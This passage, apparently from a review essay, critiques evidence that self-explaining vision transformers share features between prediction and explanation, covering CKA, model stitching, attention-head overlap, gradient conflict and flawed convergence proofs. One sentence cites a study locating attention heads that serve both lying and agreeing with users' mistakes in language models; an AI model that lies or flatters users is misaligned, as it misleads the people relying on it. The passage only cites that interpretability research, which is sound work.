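The choice of layers could matter a great deal. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on different datasets have similar early layers but dissimilar later ones, so a high similarity score in an early layer would reveal little about prediction and explanation specifically. It also matters whether the features come from the class token, which the classification head uses, or from the patches that an explainer has to score. The text doesn't specify this either.

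AutoGnothi has both a frozen backbone and a side network, and it is also unclear which one the comparison treated as its backbone. If it used the frozen backbone, the CKA with the original is exactly 1, because they are the same network. If it used the side network, some similarity is still there by design, because every block of the side network receives a reduced copy of the classifier's features.

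Even a random reduction preserves much of the arrangement. AutoGnothi's side network for ViT-base is 96 numbers wide. If the classifier's features vary equally in ten independent directions, mixing them at random into 96 numbers gives an expected CKA of about 0.95, or about 0.81 with fifty directions. The side network's blocks then transform these numbers further, so its actual scores could be lower or higher. A separate explainer like that of Covert and colleagues receives only the picture, and training can change all its weights, so its features need not stay close to the classifier's.

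Among the paper's designs, greater similarity to the classifier also doesn't mean better explanations. Froyo adds an explanation head to the classifier's frozen backbone, so its backbone features have a CKA of 1 with the classifier's, yet its explanations scored about as badly as random ones. The separate explainer could develop quite different features, and it explained almost as well as AutoGnothi.

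The paper also attributes the poor deletion score of AutoGnothi's widest side network to lower feature similarity, but gives no CKA scores for the different widths. That network also had the best insertion score, so even if similarity did drop, it would be unclear whether the drop made the explanations worse.

An untrained side network would be a useful control. If its CKA with the classifier were nearly as high as the trained one's, the score would mostly reflect how the networks are connected. *FlyPrompt* (2026) uses another approach for several small modules, called experts, trained on one frozen backbone. It removes the backbone's shared contribution from each expert's features and calculates CKA on the remainder.

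Researchers could train one AutoGnothi side network to classify and another to explain, remove from each network's features everything that a linear formula can predict from the frozen features, and compare what is left using CKA. A high CKA would suggest that the two tasks led to similar new features. The two side networks would need separate random starting weights. AutoGnothi's explainer normally starts from the surrogate, which has already learned to predict, so it could inherit similar features even if explaining doesn't require them.

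### How much the score depends on the measurement

CKA detects some real differences between networks. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match corresponding layers in networks with different random starting weights, where earlier measures failed. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures on image models and found linear CKA among the best at separating trained networks from untrained ones. Ranking several trained explainers of one classifier requires a finer distinction than separating trained from untrained networks, and the details of the measurement may matter more.

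In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the code from five studies and found 12 variants of the CKA formula. The variants gave widely different scores for the same pair of datasets, and no simple conversion turned one into another. *Gnothi Seauton* cites Kornblith and colleagues for CKA but doesn't specify a variant.

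The standard CKA formula also overestimates similarity when there are few inputs, with an error that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number. For its text experiments, *Gnothi Seauton* validated the models on 256 random reviews after each round of training, partly to allow frequent CKA measurements. Two unrelated sets of 768 random features would have an expected CKA of about 0.75 with 256 inputs, but about 0.07 with 10,000.

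Features in real networks usually vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the chance level much lower than 0.75. The bias also probably didn't produce AutoGnothi's lead, because its side network for BERT has only 192 features per word. Random features of that width would score about 0.57 against the original's 768, lower than random features of full width would. Using the unbiased estimates that Cloos and colleagues describe for the quantities in the formula would avoid the problem.

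Scores also vary with the inputs. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured CKA between 64 image models on 23 datasets and checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. This held best for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less well for classifiers and for models trained on images with captions. Architecture and size mattered much less than the training objective. The scores of moderately similar pairs varied most between datasets.

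They also compared the similarity of two models with the difference in their accuracy. On datasets from a single domain, such as one kind of object, more similar models tended to have closer accuracy. This relationship was consistently weak on specialised datasets, such as medical images, and varied widely on datasets with many kinds of object. One CKA comparison on one dataset is therefore limited evidence about how similarly two models behave.

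Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that linear CKA depends only on the distances between all pairs of inputs, up to a common scale. Other measures use less of this information. Neighbour overlap, for instance, compares only which inputs are closest to each other. A change that alters the distances but keeps their order can lower CKA without changing any input's neighbours, so two networks can agree by neighbour overlap and disagree by CKA. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) criticises CKA for ignoring the curved surface on which the features may lie, and for behaving differently at different scales of data.

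Shi and colleagues also examined a recent dispute over whether larger models become more alike. Earlier researchers had calibrated CKA by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its features for a cow might be paired with the other model's features for a tractor. Any similarity that survives the shuffling is due to chance. They took the highest score over all pairs of layers, and after calibration most of the trend towards greater similarity disappeared.

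The highest of many scores is likely to be high partly by chance, and the score expected by chance rises when features vary in more directions. For one family of language models, calibrating the highest score changed a measure of the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues used a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction. So the choice of layers and the correction for chance can reverse a conclusion drawn from CKA, and *Gnothi Seauton*'s text describes neither.

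A higher score is not always better, either. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) deals with image search, where upgrading the model normally means processing the whole image collection again. To avoid this, the method stores extra features alongside the old model's features for later use. Extra features from a self-supervised model had a CKA of only 0.27 with the old features and worked very well, because they added information that the old ones lacked. Extra features from another version of the old model had a CKA of about 0.7. However, storing only zeros also gave a very low CKA and was useless. An explainer might similarly benefit from information that a classifier has discarded, and copying the classifier's features more closely would then make the explainer worse.

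### Model stitching

Researchers can also test directly whether one network can work with another's features. In model stitching, they cut two trained networks at some layer and connect the front of network A to the back of network B:

$$F(x) = T_B\big(S(R_A(x))\big)$$

Here R_A is the part of A up to the cut, T_B is the part of B after it, and S is the stitching layer, which converts R_A's output into input for T_B. Only S is trained. It is usually an affine map, which multiplies the features by a matrix and adds a constant, so it can rotate and stretch them but can't do much new computation. The result is the combined network's accuracy, often given as a percentage of B's accuracy.

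Stitching gives sensible results in the farm example. If B classifies using the animal number, combining it with a network that stores only that number gives 100% accuracy. A network that stores only brightness can't supply the number, whatever S does. CKA nevertheless ranks the brightness network above the number network.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched together convolutional networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. At most layers, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. The worst result came from stitching after the first layer of ResNet-20, where the combined network reached 80% of the original accuracy.

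These results came from training S to make the combined network's final output correct or close to B's. Fitting S to reproduce B's features at the cut as closely as possible instead made accuracy collapse at several layers. This is probably because the closest overall fit, like CKA, weights high-variance directions most, while B's later layers may depend on other directions.

Csiszárik and colleagues also measured CKA for the stitched networks. The scores did not reliably indicate accuracy, and stitchings that worked well could have different scores. They cite a similar 2021 finding by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who trained networks on one task after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically while CKA stayed constant.

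Stitching can also mislead, because it can succeed when two networks rely on different evidence. Suppose A recognises cows by their shape and B by the grass around them. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, S can learn to translate A's signal for the shape into the signal B uses for grass. The combined network then classifies cows correctly even though A and B respond to different things.

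Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's features at the cut are almost the same as those for a real picture. If the real picture is the cow, the new image may contain nothing that B would recognise as grass. They train S on such images to reproduce B's response to them, and then test the combined network on ordinary pictures. If A and B use the same evidence, B responds to the new image much as it does to the original, and S learns a translation that also works on real pictures. If they use different evidence, S learns the wrong translation and the combined network does poorly on the test.

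With this method, networks trained to use different visual cues no longer appeared misleadingly similar. Networks trained to resist image changes designed to fool them were also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching results had suggested.

### A better test of feature sharing

AutoGnothi's explanation scores are better evidence of useful shared features than its CKA scores, because its side network produced good explanations from the features of a backbone trained only to predict. But the side network has 2.4 million weights and a block for every layer, so it could compute new features of its own, which a stitching layer has much less capacity to do.

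Researchers could therefore stitch a ViT classifier to a separately trained explainer with the same architecture. They would connect the front of the classifier to the back of the explainer with an affine map trained on the explanation loss, and would also connect the two in the opposite direction and measure classification accuracy. The explainer of Covert and colleagues starts from a trained classifier, so for this test it should have independent starting weights. Otherwise the two networks might fit together only because of their common origin.

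Interpreting the results would require two comparisons. Stitching together two explainers with different starting weights would show how much stitching itself reduces explanation quality. Replacing the classifier with a self-supervised network, trained without the labels, would show how well general image features support explanation. If the classifier's features worked nearly as well as another explainer's, and clearly better than the self-supervised network's, this would favour the link between prediction and explanation that *Gnothi Seauton* proposes. If the self-supervised features worked as well as the classifier's, the two tasks would share little beyond general image features.

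A version that takes less compute would keep AutoGnothi's side network and change only the frozen backbone it reads, while still training the side network to explain the original classifier. Li and colleagues did something similar with language models and found that close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B could explain it about as well as it explained itself. For ImageNette, each additional backbone would require training only a few million weights.

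A layer can pass a stitching test in both directions even if the prediction and the explanation use none of the same features. In the farm example, a layer with both numbers could supply the animal number to the prediction and brightness to the explanation. To rule this out, researchers have to change parts of one network and measure the effect on both outputs. One way to do this is circuit overlap, which compares how important each attention head is for the two tasks.

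## Which layers and attention heads serve both tasks

Yoshikawa and colleagues measured circuit overlap in their CLIP models to find out whether predictions and explanations come from separate parts of the backbone. The overlap was positive on all ten datasets, but it was about as high in classifiers that had never been trained to explain, so it may reflect little more than the fact that both outputs pass through the same transformer. Their experiments with adding explanation to selected layers are better evidence, and suggest that the layers serving both tasks are in the second half of the network.

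### How to score an attention head

The most direct way to find out how much a head matters is to replace its output with zeros and see how the loss changes, but this takes a separate run for every head. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) estimates the change for all heads at once. One forward run gives each head's output, and one backward run gives the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products estimates how much the loss would fall if the output were removed. If a head outputs (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), removing the output would lower the loss by about 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

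Yoshikawa and colleagues calculated this product at every position, meaning each patch and the class token. They dropped the sign and averaged over 256 images:

$$e[\ell,h] = \frac{1}{BS}\sum_{b,s}\left|\,z_{b,s,h}\cdot\nabla_{z_{b,s,h}}\mathcal{L}\,\right|$$

Here z is the output of head h in layer ℓ for image b at position s, B is the number of images and S the number of positions. Using the prediction loss for 𝓛 gives one list of scores, and using the explanation loss gives another. ViT-B/32, the smaller CLIP backbone, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each list has 144 entries. Circuit overlap is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the lists:

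$$\rho_{\text{circ}} = \mathrm{Pearson}\big(e^{\text{cls}},\, e^{\text{exp}}\big)$$

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the head's output shrinks to zero. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared similar estimates in a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, with the measured effects of replacing each head's output. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.983, but only 0.60 between the two rankings of the heads. The estimates identified the most important heads well but ordered the rest less reliably. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts large errors for some models and small ones for others, even on the same task. Yoshikawa and colleagues report no such check for their ViTs.

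A high score also doesn't show what a head does. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) notes that heads with very different attention patterns can have similar scores. A head that carried evidence of a cow to the class token and information about the background to the patches would count as important for both tasks.

### Overlap in the whole network and within layers

In the jointly trained ViT-B/32 models, circuit overlap averaged 0.49, ranging from 0.22 on traffic signs to 0.75 on handwritten digits. Some of this spread could be noise. The prediction loss is close to zero for pictures that a model classifies correctly and confidently, so a few difficult pictures largely determine the prediction scores. The ordinary traffic-sign classifier is 98.9% accurate, so it would misclassify about three pictures out of 256.

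The larger ViT-L/14 has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and its overlap averaged 0.90, ranging from 0.83 to 0.96. Traffic signs now had the highest value. Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest that greater capacity removed the apparent specialisation, but they also note that ViT-L/14 learned from Grad-CAM instead of KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM calculates its maps from the gradients of the class score, so training the model's explanations to match them may favour the heads that matter for classification. Measuring overlap in ViT-B/32 with Grad-CAM targets would separate the effect of the targets from that of model size.

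Larger language models do not always share more attention heads between tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the ten most important heads for each of two tasks and found five in common in GPT-2 Large but none in the larger GPT-2 XL.

Yoshikawa and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer. In ViT-B/32, it was between 0.90 and 0.98 in each of the first six layers and fell to 0.43 in the last. In ViT-L/14, it stayed above 0.97 for nine layers and was 0.43 and 0.49 in the last two.

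Overlap across the whole network can be high when the same layers matter for both tasks, even if different heads matter within some of those layers. For traffic signs in ViT-L/14, the overall overlap was 0.96, but the correlations within the last two layers were −0.10 and 0.28.

Yoshikawa and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a backbone until the late layers, where the heads specialise. However, part of the decline in sharing follows from where the two losses get their input. No information moves between positions after the last attention layer, so that layer's heads affect the prediction loss only through their output at the class token, and the explanation loss only through their output at the patches. A last-layer head's two scores therefore come from entirely different positions. In earlier layers, a head's output at any position can still reach both the class token and the patches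 through later attention.

Features for other pairs of tasks also diverge in later layers. *ViT-Split* (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a ViT, one to outline objects and the other to detect them, and found using CKA that their features stayed similar in the early layers but diverged in the later ones. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) found that the last few attention layers have most of the direct effect on CLIP's image features, so differences between tasks are likely to appear there.

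Specialised heads in late layers may also reduce accuracy. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) modified a ViT so that some heads specialised in locating objects. Making this change two layers before the end, instead of in the last layer, reduced the loss of classification accuracy to 0.4 or 0.7 percentage points, depending on the classifier type. Later layers can still pass the spatial information to the class token.

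### Whether explanation training creates the overlap

If learning to explain made a network reuse its prediction heads, the overlap between the heads used for prediction and explanation should rise during explanation training. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore measured this overlap in three versions of each classifier. The third is a prediction-only classifier with the explainability vector from ImageNet added. The table also gives the rank correlation between each version's explanations and the KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM targets. One of the ten datasets differs between the two measures.

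| Version | Overlap, ViT-B/32 | Rank correlation, ViT-B/32 | Overlap, ViT-L/14 | Rank correlation, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.54 | −0.145 | 0.90 | −0.069 |
| Joint training | 0.49 | 0.242 | 0.90 | 0.123 |
| Prediction only plus vector | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.77 | 0.117 |

Joint training did not detectably change overlap in either backbone (p = 0.63 and p = 0.70). Ten datasets are too few to rule out a modest change, but a large increase is unlikely. Yoshikawa and colleagues infer that the coupling already exists in ordinary classifiers and comes from the attention layers that both outputs share.

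The same result makes overlap a poor sign that a model's explanations use the computation behind its predictions. The prediction-only classifiers ranked the patches slightly worse than chance, yet had as much overlap as the models that had learned to explain. In ViT-L/14, adding the vector improved the explanations almost as much as joint training did, while overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.77. Overlap was only 0.58 in the ImageNet model that supplied the vector, so adding the vector probably transferred some of that model's structure.

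### What unrelated tasks have in common

Two losses can produce similar head scores just because both are multiplied by the size of the head's output. Suppose three heads have outputs of 10, 2 and 1. The gradients are 1, 2 and 3 for the prediction loss and 3, 2 and 1 for the explanation loss, so the prediction loss is most sensitive to the third head and the explanation loss to the first. The scores are then 10, 4 and 3 for prediction and 30, 4 and 1 for explanation. These scores correlate at 0.999, although the gradients correlate at −1.

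A third loss, unrelated to classification, would show how much overlap to expect between any two tasks. For example, the patch outputs could be compared with the brightness of each patch instead of its attribution. If the brightness loss had an overlap of about 0.5 with the prediction loss in ViT-B/32, the reported 0.49 would not be evidence of a special link between prediction and explanation, but if the overlap were close to zero, the case for such a link would be much stronger. Yoshikawa and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

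Results from language models suggest that the baseline overlap between tasks could be high. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) used nearly the same score to rank the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B on 14 tasks, and the rankings correlated positively for every pair of tasks. One of the lowest rank correlations was 0.13, between a reading task and a task about cause and effect. Even so, 71% of the heads in the top 30% for one of these tasks were also in the top 30% for the other, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

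Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such shared parts are specific to the tasks. For each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, they identified a circuit, meaning the set of attention heads and fully connected blocks that scored highly on most examples. They removed circuits from five language models and measured accuracy. With their main scoring method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When they built the circuits from individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same large components while using different neurons inside them.

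In that study, the circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, of which 14 were fully connected blocks rather than attention heads. The scoring method also greatly affected the results. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had less in common than circuits found by the main method for different tasks. An overlap of 0.49 from one method could therefore change considerably with another.

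Some studies of language models measure how many heads two tasks share and also apply stricter tests. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looked for heads that serve both lying and agreeing with a user's mistakes. It compared the number of shared heads with the number expected by chance, checked whether their outputs pointed in similar directions for both tasks, and used activation patching to confirm their effects. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) removed each task's most important heads. An equivalent test in a self-explaining ViT would check whether removing the top heads for prediction harms the explanations more than removing the top heads for brightness.

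### Adding explanation to half of the layers

Yoshikawa and colleagues intervened on whole layers. They split the explainability vector into parts for the first six and last six layers of ViT-B/32, and added each part separately to prediction-only classifiers. The table gives averages over ten datasets. The last column is the share of images in which the model and KernelSHAP ranked the same patch highest, which would be about 0.02 by chance.

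| Part of the vector added | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Same top patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | −0.147 | 0.009 |
| First six layers | 0.912 | −0.147 | 0.009 |
| Last six layers | 0.913 | 0.148 | 0.109 |
| Whole vector | 0.911 | 0.204 | 0.132 |

The whole vector raised the rank correlation by 0.351. The part for the last six layers raised it by 0.295, which is 84% of the whole vector's gain, and gave 82% of the gain in choosing the top patch. Its share of the rank-correlation gain was between 75% and 95% on nine datasets and 58% on handwritten digits. The part for the first six layers had no effect.

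The first part is shorter than the second, but its length can't explain the failure. When the researchers shrank the whole vector to 0.4 times its length, making it slightly shorter than the first part as added here, the rank correlation still reached 0.120.

This is causal evidence, unlike circuit overlap, because the classifiers differ only in the weights that the researchers changed. The new ability to explain depends mainly on changes in the last six layers. Those changes alone account for 84% of the gain, and changes in the first six layers alone account for 0%, which leaves 16% unexplained. Changes in the early layers may help only once the late layers have changed too. For example, an early layer might preserve a detail that the original late layers do not use. A small part of the vector also lies outside the twelve layers, and the researchers did not test its contribution separately.

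The experiment shows where the network changes, but not where the whole attribution is computed. The modified late layers still use the output of the first six layers, which learned only to predict. How little has to change suggests that features from the middle of a classifier already contain much of what an explanation needs. This is more useful evidence of sharing than the head scores. It also fits the results of *Gnothi Seauton*, where a side network with access to every layer explained well but a new head on the frozen last layer did not.

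The 84% figure also depends on what rank correlation measures. Reversing the original classifier's ranking of the patches would change its rank correlation from −0.147 to 0.147, which is almost exactly the value reached by adding the part for the last six layers. The modified layers may do more than reverse the ranking, but the researchers don't report how often a reversed ranking would rank the right patch first.

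In another control, they trained the ImageNet model on explanations shuffled between images, so that a picture of a cow might be paired with the map for a tractor. The resulting vector gave 96% of the full gain in rank correlation but only 57% of the gain in choosing the top patch. Much of the improvement in rank correlation therefore comes from general patterns that do not depend on matching each picture with its own explanation. The last six layers gave 82% of the gain in choosing the top patch, so the part that does depend on the match also seems to lie mostly in those layers.

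The intervention also does not identify particular heads. Besides attention heads, each layer contains fully connected parts and normalisation steps, which rescale the features. The last six layers contain 89% of the squared length of the vector's changes to the normalisation before the fully connected parts. The changes to the attention weights are split almost evenly between the two halves of the network.

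On three datasets, the researchers also recalculated the head scores for the explanation loss after adding the vector. The last six layers accounted for 53.5% of the total change, barely more than the 50% that an even spread would give. The five heads whose scores changed most, out of 144, accounted for 10.8%, about three times their even share, and most of them were in the last layer.

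## What the proofs guarantee

If the backbone is frozen and the classification head is untouched, the model computes the same class scores as before, so its accuracy cannot change. This requires no theorem or experiment to establish, but *Gnothi Seauton* checks it by running the original classifier and the finished AutoGnothi model on the same input and comparing their outputs.

Frozen features can preserve accuracy without containing enough information for an explanation. If a classifier's last layer kept only the class scores, two pictures with the same scores would have identical features, even if the cow were on the left in one and on the right in the other. The classifier would be just as accurate, but no explanation head on that layer could locate the cow. AutoGnothi and Froyo both keep their accuracy by construction, but only AutoGnothi explained well.

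### When a joint step raises the prediction loss

Joint training changes the backbone, so accuracy can fall. For one small training step, the gradients of the two losses determine whether the prediction loss rises. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss, h the gradient of the explanation loss and w the weight on the explanation loss. A step of size η changes the network's weights by −η(g + wh). *CORD* (2026), which combines two training signals for AI agents, gives the resulting change in the first loss:

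$$\Delta L_{\text{pred}} \approx -\eta\left(\|g\|^2 + w\, g\cdot h\right)$$

For example, a network with two weights might have gradients g = (1, 0) and h = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they conflict because g·h = −0.6 is negative. The prediction loss changes by −η(1 − 0.6w) and the explanation loss by −η(w − 0.6).

| Weight on explanation | Change in prediction loss | Change in explanation loss |
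|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7η | +0.1η |
| 1 | −0.4η | −0.4η |
| 2 | +0.2η | −1.4η |

The step harms prediction only when w exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67. When w is between 0.6 and 1.67, both losses fall even though the gradients are 127 degrees apart. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) distinguishes a conflict between two tasks' gradients from a conflict between the combined step and one of the tasks. *Gnothi Seauton* measured the first kind in Duo, so its measurements don't show that the steps were harming prediction.

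The threshold also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the prediction gradient were a hundredth as long and pointed the same way, the threshold would drop from 1.67 to about 0.017. A classifier that has nearly finished training has a short prediction gradient, so even a small weight on explanation can raise its prediction loss at first. This may have happened to Duo if it started from the finished ImageNette classifier. Later steps could have lowered the loss again, so the one-step calculation doesn't determine the final accuracy.

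### Whether removing the conflict helps

Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network for several tasks, have developed many methods to reduce gradient conflict. One of the best known, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. In the example, g becomes (0.64, 0.48) and h becomes (0, 0.8), which add up to (0.64, 1.28). The plain sum with w = 1 is (0.4, 0.8), so PCGrad's step is 1.6 times as long but points in the same direction.

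This happens whenever two conflicting gradients have equal length. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) proves that, under a similar condition, several other methods also reduce to equal weights for two tasks. These methods can differ from a plain sum when one gradient is much longer. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem whose loss forms a steep valley. The longer gradient makes ordinary training jump between the valley's walls without moving along its floor.

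In larger experiments, a weighted sum with well-chosen weights has done at least as well as specialised methods. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90%, which is equivalent to changing its weight, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. The results of five specialised methods all fell on the resulting trade-off curve. When they replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had far less training data, a tuned weighted sum did better on both languages than any specialised method.

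Xin and colleagues also prove that if the losses are convex, meaning that they never rise above a straight line between two of their points, each best possible trade-off can be reached by some choice of weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. In their experiments, the researchers found that testing only a few learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better just because its competitor had a poor learning rate.

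Gradient conflict also predicts test accuracy poorly. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, split a set of small photographs into 20 classification tasks and trained three of them alongside different groups of the others. More conflict was associated with worse optimisation but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. Fish classification was most accurate when trained with the group that caused the most conflict.

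Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) found in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* that conflicts arise naturally in joint training and hardly depend on the size of the network or the weights on the tasks. But larger networks tended to gain more accuracy from joint training, and equal weights rarely gave the best accuracy.

Some recent papers still defend special methods for handling conflict between tasks. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues that a fixed weighted sum is flawed when a main task conflicts with an auxiliary one, and cites a "negative ratio" of 53.8% as evidence of conflict. If this is the share of measurements in which the gradients conflicted, it is only slightly above the 50% expected from unrelated gradients. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) reports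 that its method outperformed separate networks for each task, but a tuned weighted sum might have done so too. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), by contrast, warns that methods designed to resolve conflicts can reduce performance.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) is closer to the case of self-explaining models. It studies classifiers trained on both labels and given explanations, which mark the relevant parts of each image. According to the paper, existing methods that add the label and explanation losses together are no more accurate in practice than ordinary training, partly because the gradients can lead the network to a bad local optimum. The same could be true of Duo. But the CLIP results show that training on a weighted sum of prediction and explanation losses doesn't always give poor results.

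### AutoGnothi's surrogate theorem

*Gnothi Seauton* gives one theorem for each of AutoGnothi's training stages. The first concerns the surrogate. After t training steps of size η, the theorem bounds the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's output for the whole picture and the surrogate's for a partly hidden one by

$$\frac{1}{2\mu}(1-\mu\eta)^t\left(L_0 - L^{\star}\right)$$

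L₀ is the loss at the start, L* is the lowest loss that training can reach, and μ is the smallest curvature of the loss. If μ is positive and the steps are small enough, the bound shrinks towards zero.

The proof that μ is positive relies on an invalid step, from the divergence being convex in the surrogate's outputs to its being convex in the surrogate's weights. For example, suppose a network outputs the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1. The squared error is convex in the output but not in the weights, because it is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, where both weights are 0. The loss of a real network can't have positive curvature everywhere in the weights either, because it would then have only one minimum, and swapping two different hidden units together with their connections gives different weights with the same outputs.

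The bound would be wrong even with a convex loss. The standard result for gradient descent is that the *excess* loss, the loss minus L*, shrinks towards zero. The proof omits L*, so its bound has the loss itself shrinking towards zero.

In the earlier example of pictures whose visible patches show only grass, the classifier's probability for "cow" is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the best surrogate outputs 0.5. With two classes, this leaves an average divergence of 0.37 that training cannot remove.

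A corrected theorem for a convex loss would show that training approaches the best surrogate the side network can represent, but not how good that surrogate is. The bound doesn't compare the side network with a fully trained surrogate, although *Gnothi Seauton* presents the theorem as a guarantee that the side network can match one. The evidence that they perform similarly comes from experiments on partly hidden inputs, where the side network's accuracy was within one percentage point of the fully trained surrogate's on all three image datasets and 2.1 points lower on Yelp reviews.

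### AutoGnothi's explainer theorem

The second theorem is sound, because its proof relies on convexity in the explainer's outputs. The explanation loss is a quadratic function of the explainer's values. The proof finds the smallest curvature of this function and obtains

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\left(L - L^{\star}\right)}$$

φ̂ is the explainer's list of values for a picture, and φ is the list of exact Shapley values. The distance between them is the square root of the summed squared errors. L is the explanation loss, and L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values. The number of patches is d, and H₍d−1₎ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), which grows slowly with d.

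In the two-patch picture, the exact values, 0.55 and 0.35, have a loss of 0.0225, which isn't zero because part of the probability appears only when both patches are visible. An explainer that outputs 0.65 and 0.25 has a loss of 0.0325, so its excess loss is 0.01. The harmonic number is 1, so the bound is √0.02, or about 0.14. The actual distance is also √0.02, since each value is off by 0.1. For a single picture, the bound always equals the distance if the explainer's values add up to the right total. Averaging over pictures can make the bound larger than the average distance.

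With 196 patches, the harmonic number is about 5.85, so an excess loss of 0.01 bounds the explanation's distance from the exact Shapley values at about 0.34. A very poor explanation can satisfy this bound. Suppose ten patches have Shapley values of 0.09 each and the rest have zero. A useless map that gives every patch the same value could be only 0.28 away from the exact one. To guarantee a typical error per patch of a tenth of the average Shapley value, the excess loss would have to be around 0.000004.

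Researchers can't normally calculate the excess loss, because finding L* requires the exact Shapley values. They could use the whole loss instead, which gives a valid but looser bound. In the two-patch example, that bound would be 0.21 even for the exact values, which have zero error.

The theorem also concerns the Shapley values of the surrogate, which can differ from those of the original classifier.

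Most importantly for shared features, the theorem doesn't show that a side network can reach a low loss, because the same inequality holds for any explainer whose values have the right total, even one that doesn't use the picture. *Gnothi Seauton* nevertheless presents the theorem as a guarantee that a side-tuned explainer can perform as well as a fully trained one. Whether frozen features are good enough for that still has to be tested by experiment.

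### The cost of adding an explainability vector

Yoshikawa and colleagues estimate how much an explainability vector raises the prediction loss of a classifier that has finished training. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the calculation for a small joint step predicts no change. The rise then depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the loss increases on either side of the minimum. If λ is the multiple of the vector that one adds, the estimate is

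$$\Delta L_{\text{pred}} \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_i \nu_i a_i^2$$

where νᵢ is the curvature in direction i and aᵢ is how far the vector extends in that direction. The directions are chosen so that their effects on the loss simply add up.

Suppose there are two directions, with curvatures 4 and 0.1, and λ is 1. The vector (0.1, 1) raises the loss by ½(4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.07. The vector (1, 0.1) has the same length but raises the loss by 2.00, because it points mostly in the direction with curvature 4.

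According to Yoshikawa and colleagues, joint training tends to produce the kind of vector that raises prediction loss less. They approximate the explainability vector as the step that best balances a lower explanation loss against a higher prediction loss. If the explanation gradient were the same in both directions, this step would go 40 times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. But the vector comes from ImageNet, and directions that are flat for ImageNet may be steep for another dataset. This could be why the car classifier lost more accuracy than the others.

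Checking this would require the curvatures for each dataset. The full curvature matrix of a network with 86 million weights has more than seven quadrillion entries, so Yoshikawa and colleagues suggest keeping only the diagonal. That ignores how changes to different weights combine, which can matter a lot when a vector changes all of them at once.

The estimate also assumes that the classifier is at a minimum and that the added vector is small. The second assumption is doubtful, since the vector can be more than twice as long as the total change training made to CLIP. The accuracy figures fit the formula poorly. If the drop in accuracy grew with the square of λ, the 0.3 percentage points lost at λ = 0.7 would become about 0.6 at 1.0 and 0.9 at 1.2, but the measured drops were 1.1 and 2.0. This is a reason not to rely on the formula for large λ, though it isn't a strict test, because accuracy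 doesn't have to change in proportion to the loss.

Under the estimate, if a classifier's prediction loss on the training data is already at its minimum, no change to the weights can lower it. Accuracy on new images can still improve, as it often does when a second task keeps a network from overfitting.

The formula contains no term for the quality of the explanations. Two vectors that improve the explanations equally can therefore reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the loss from one vector is not necessarily the smallest loss needed to produce explanations.

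## Whether the explanations make the model interpretable

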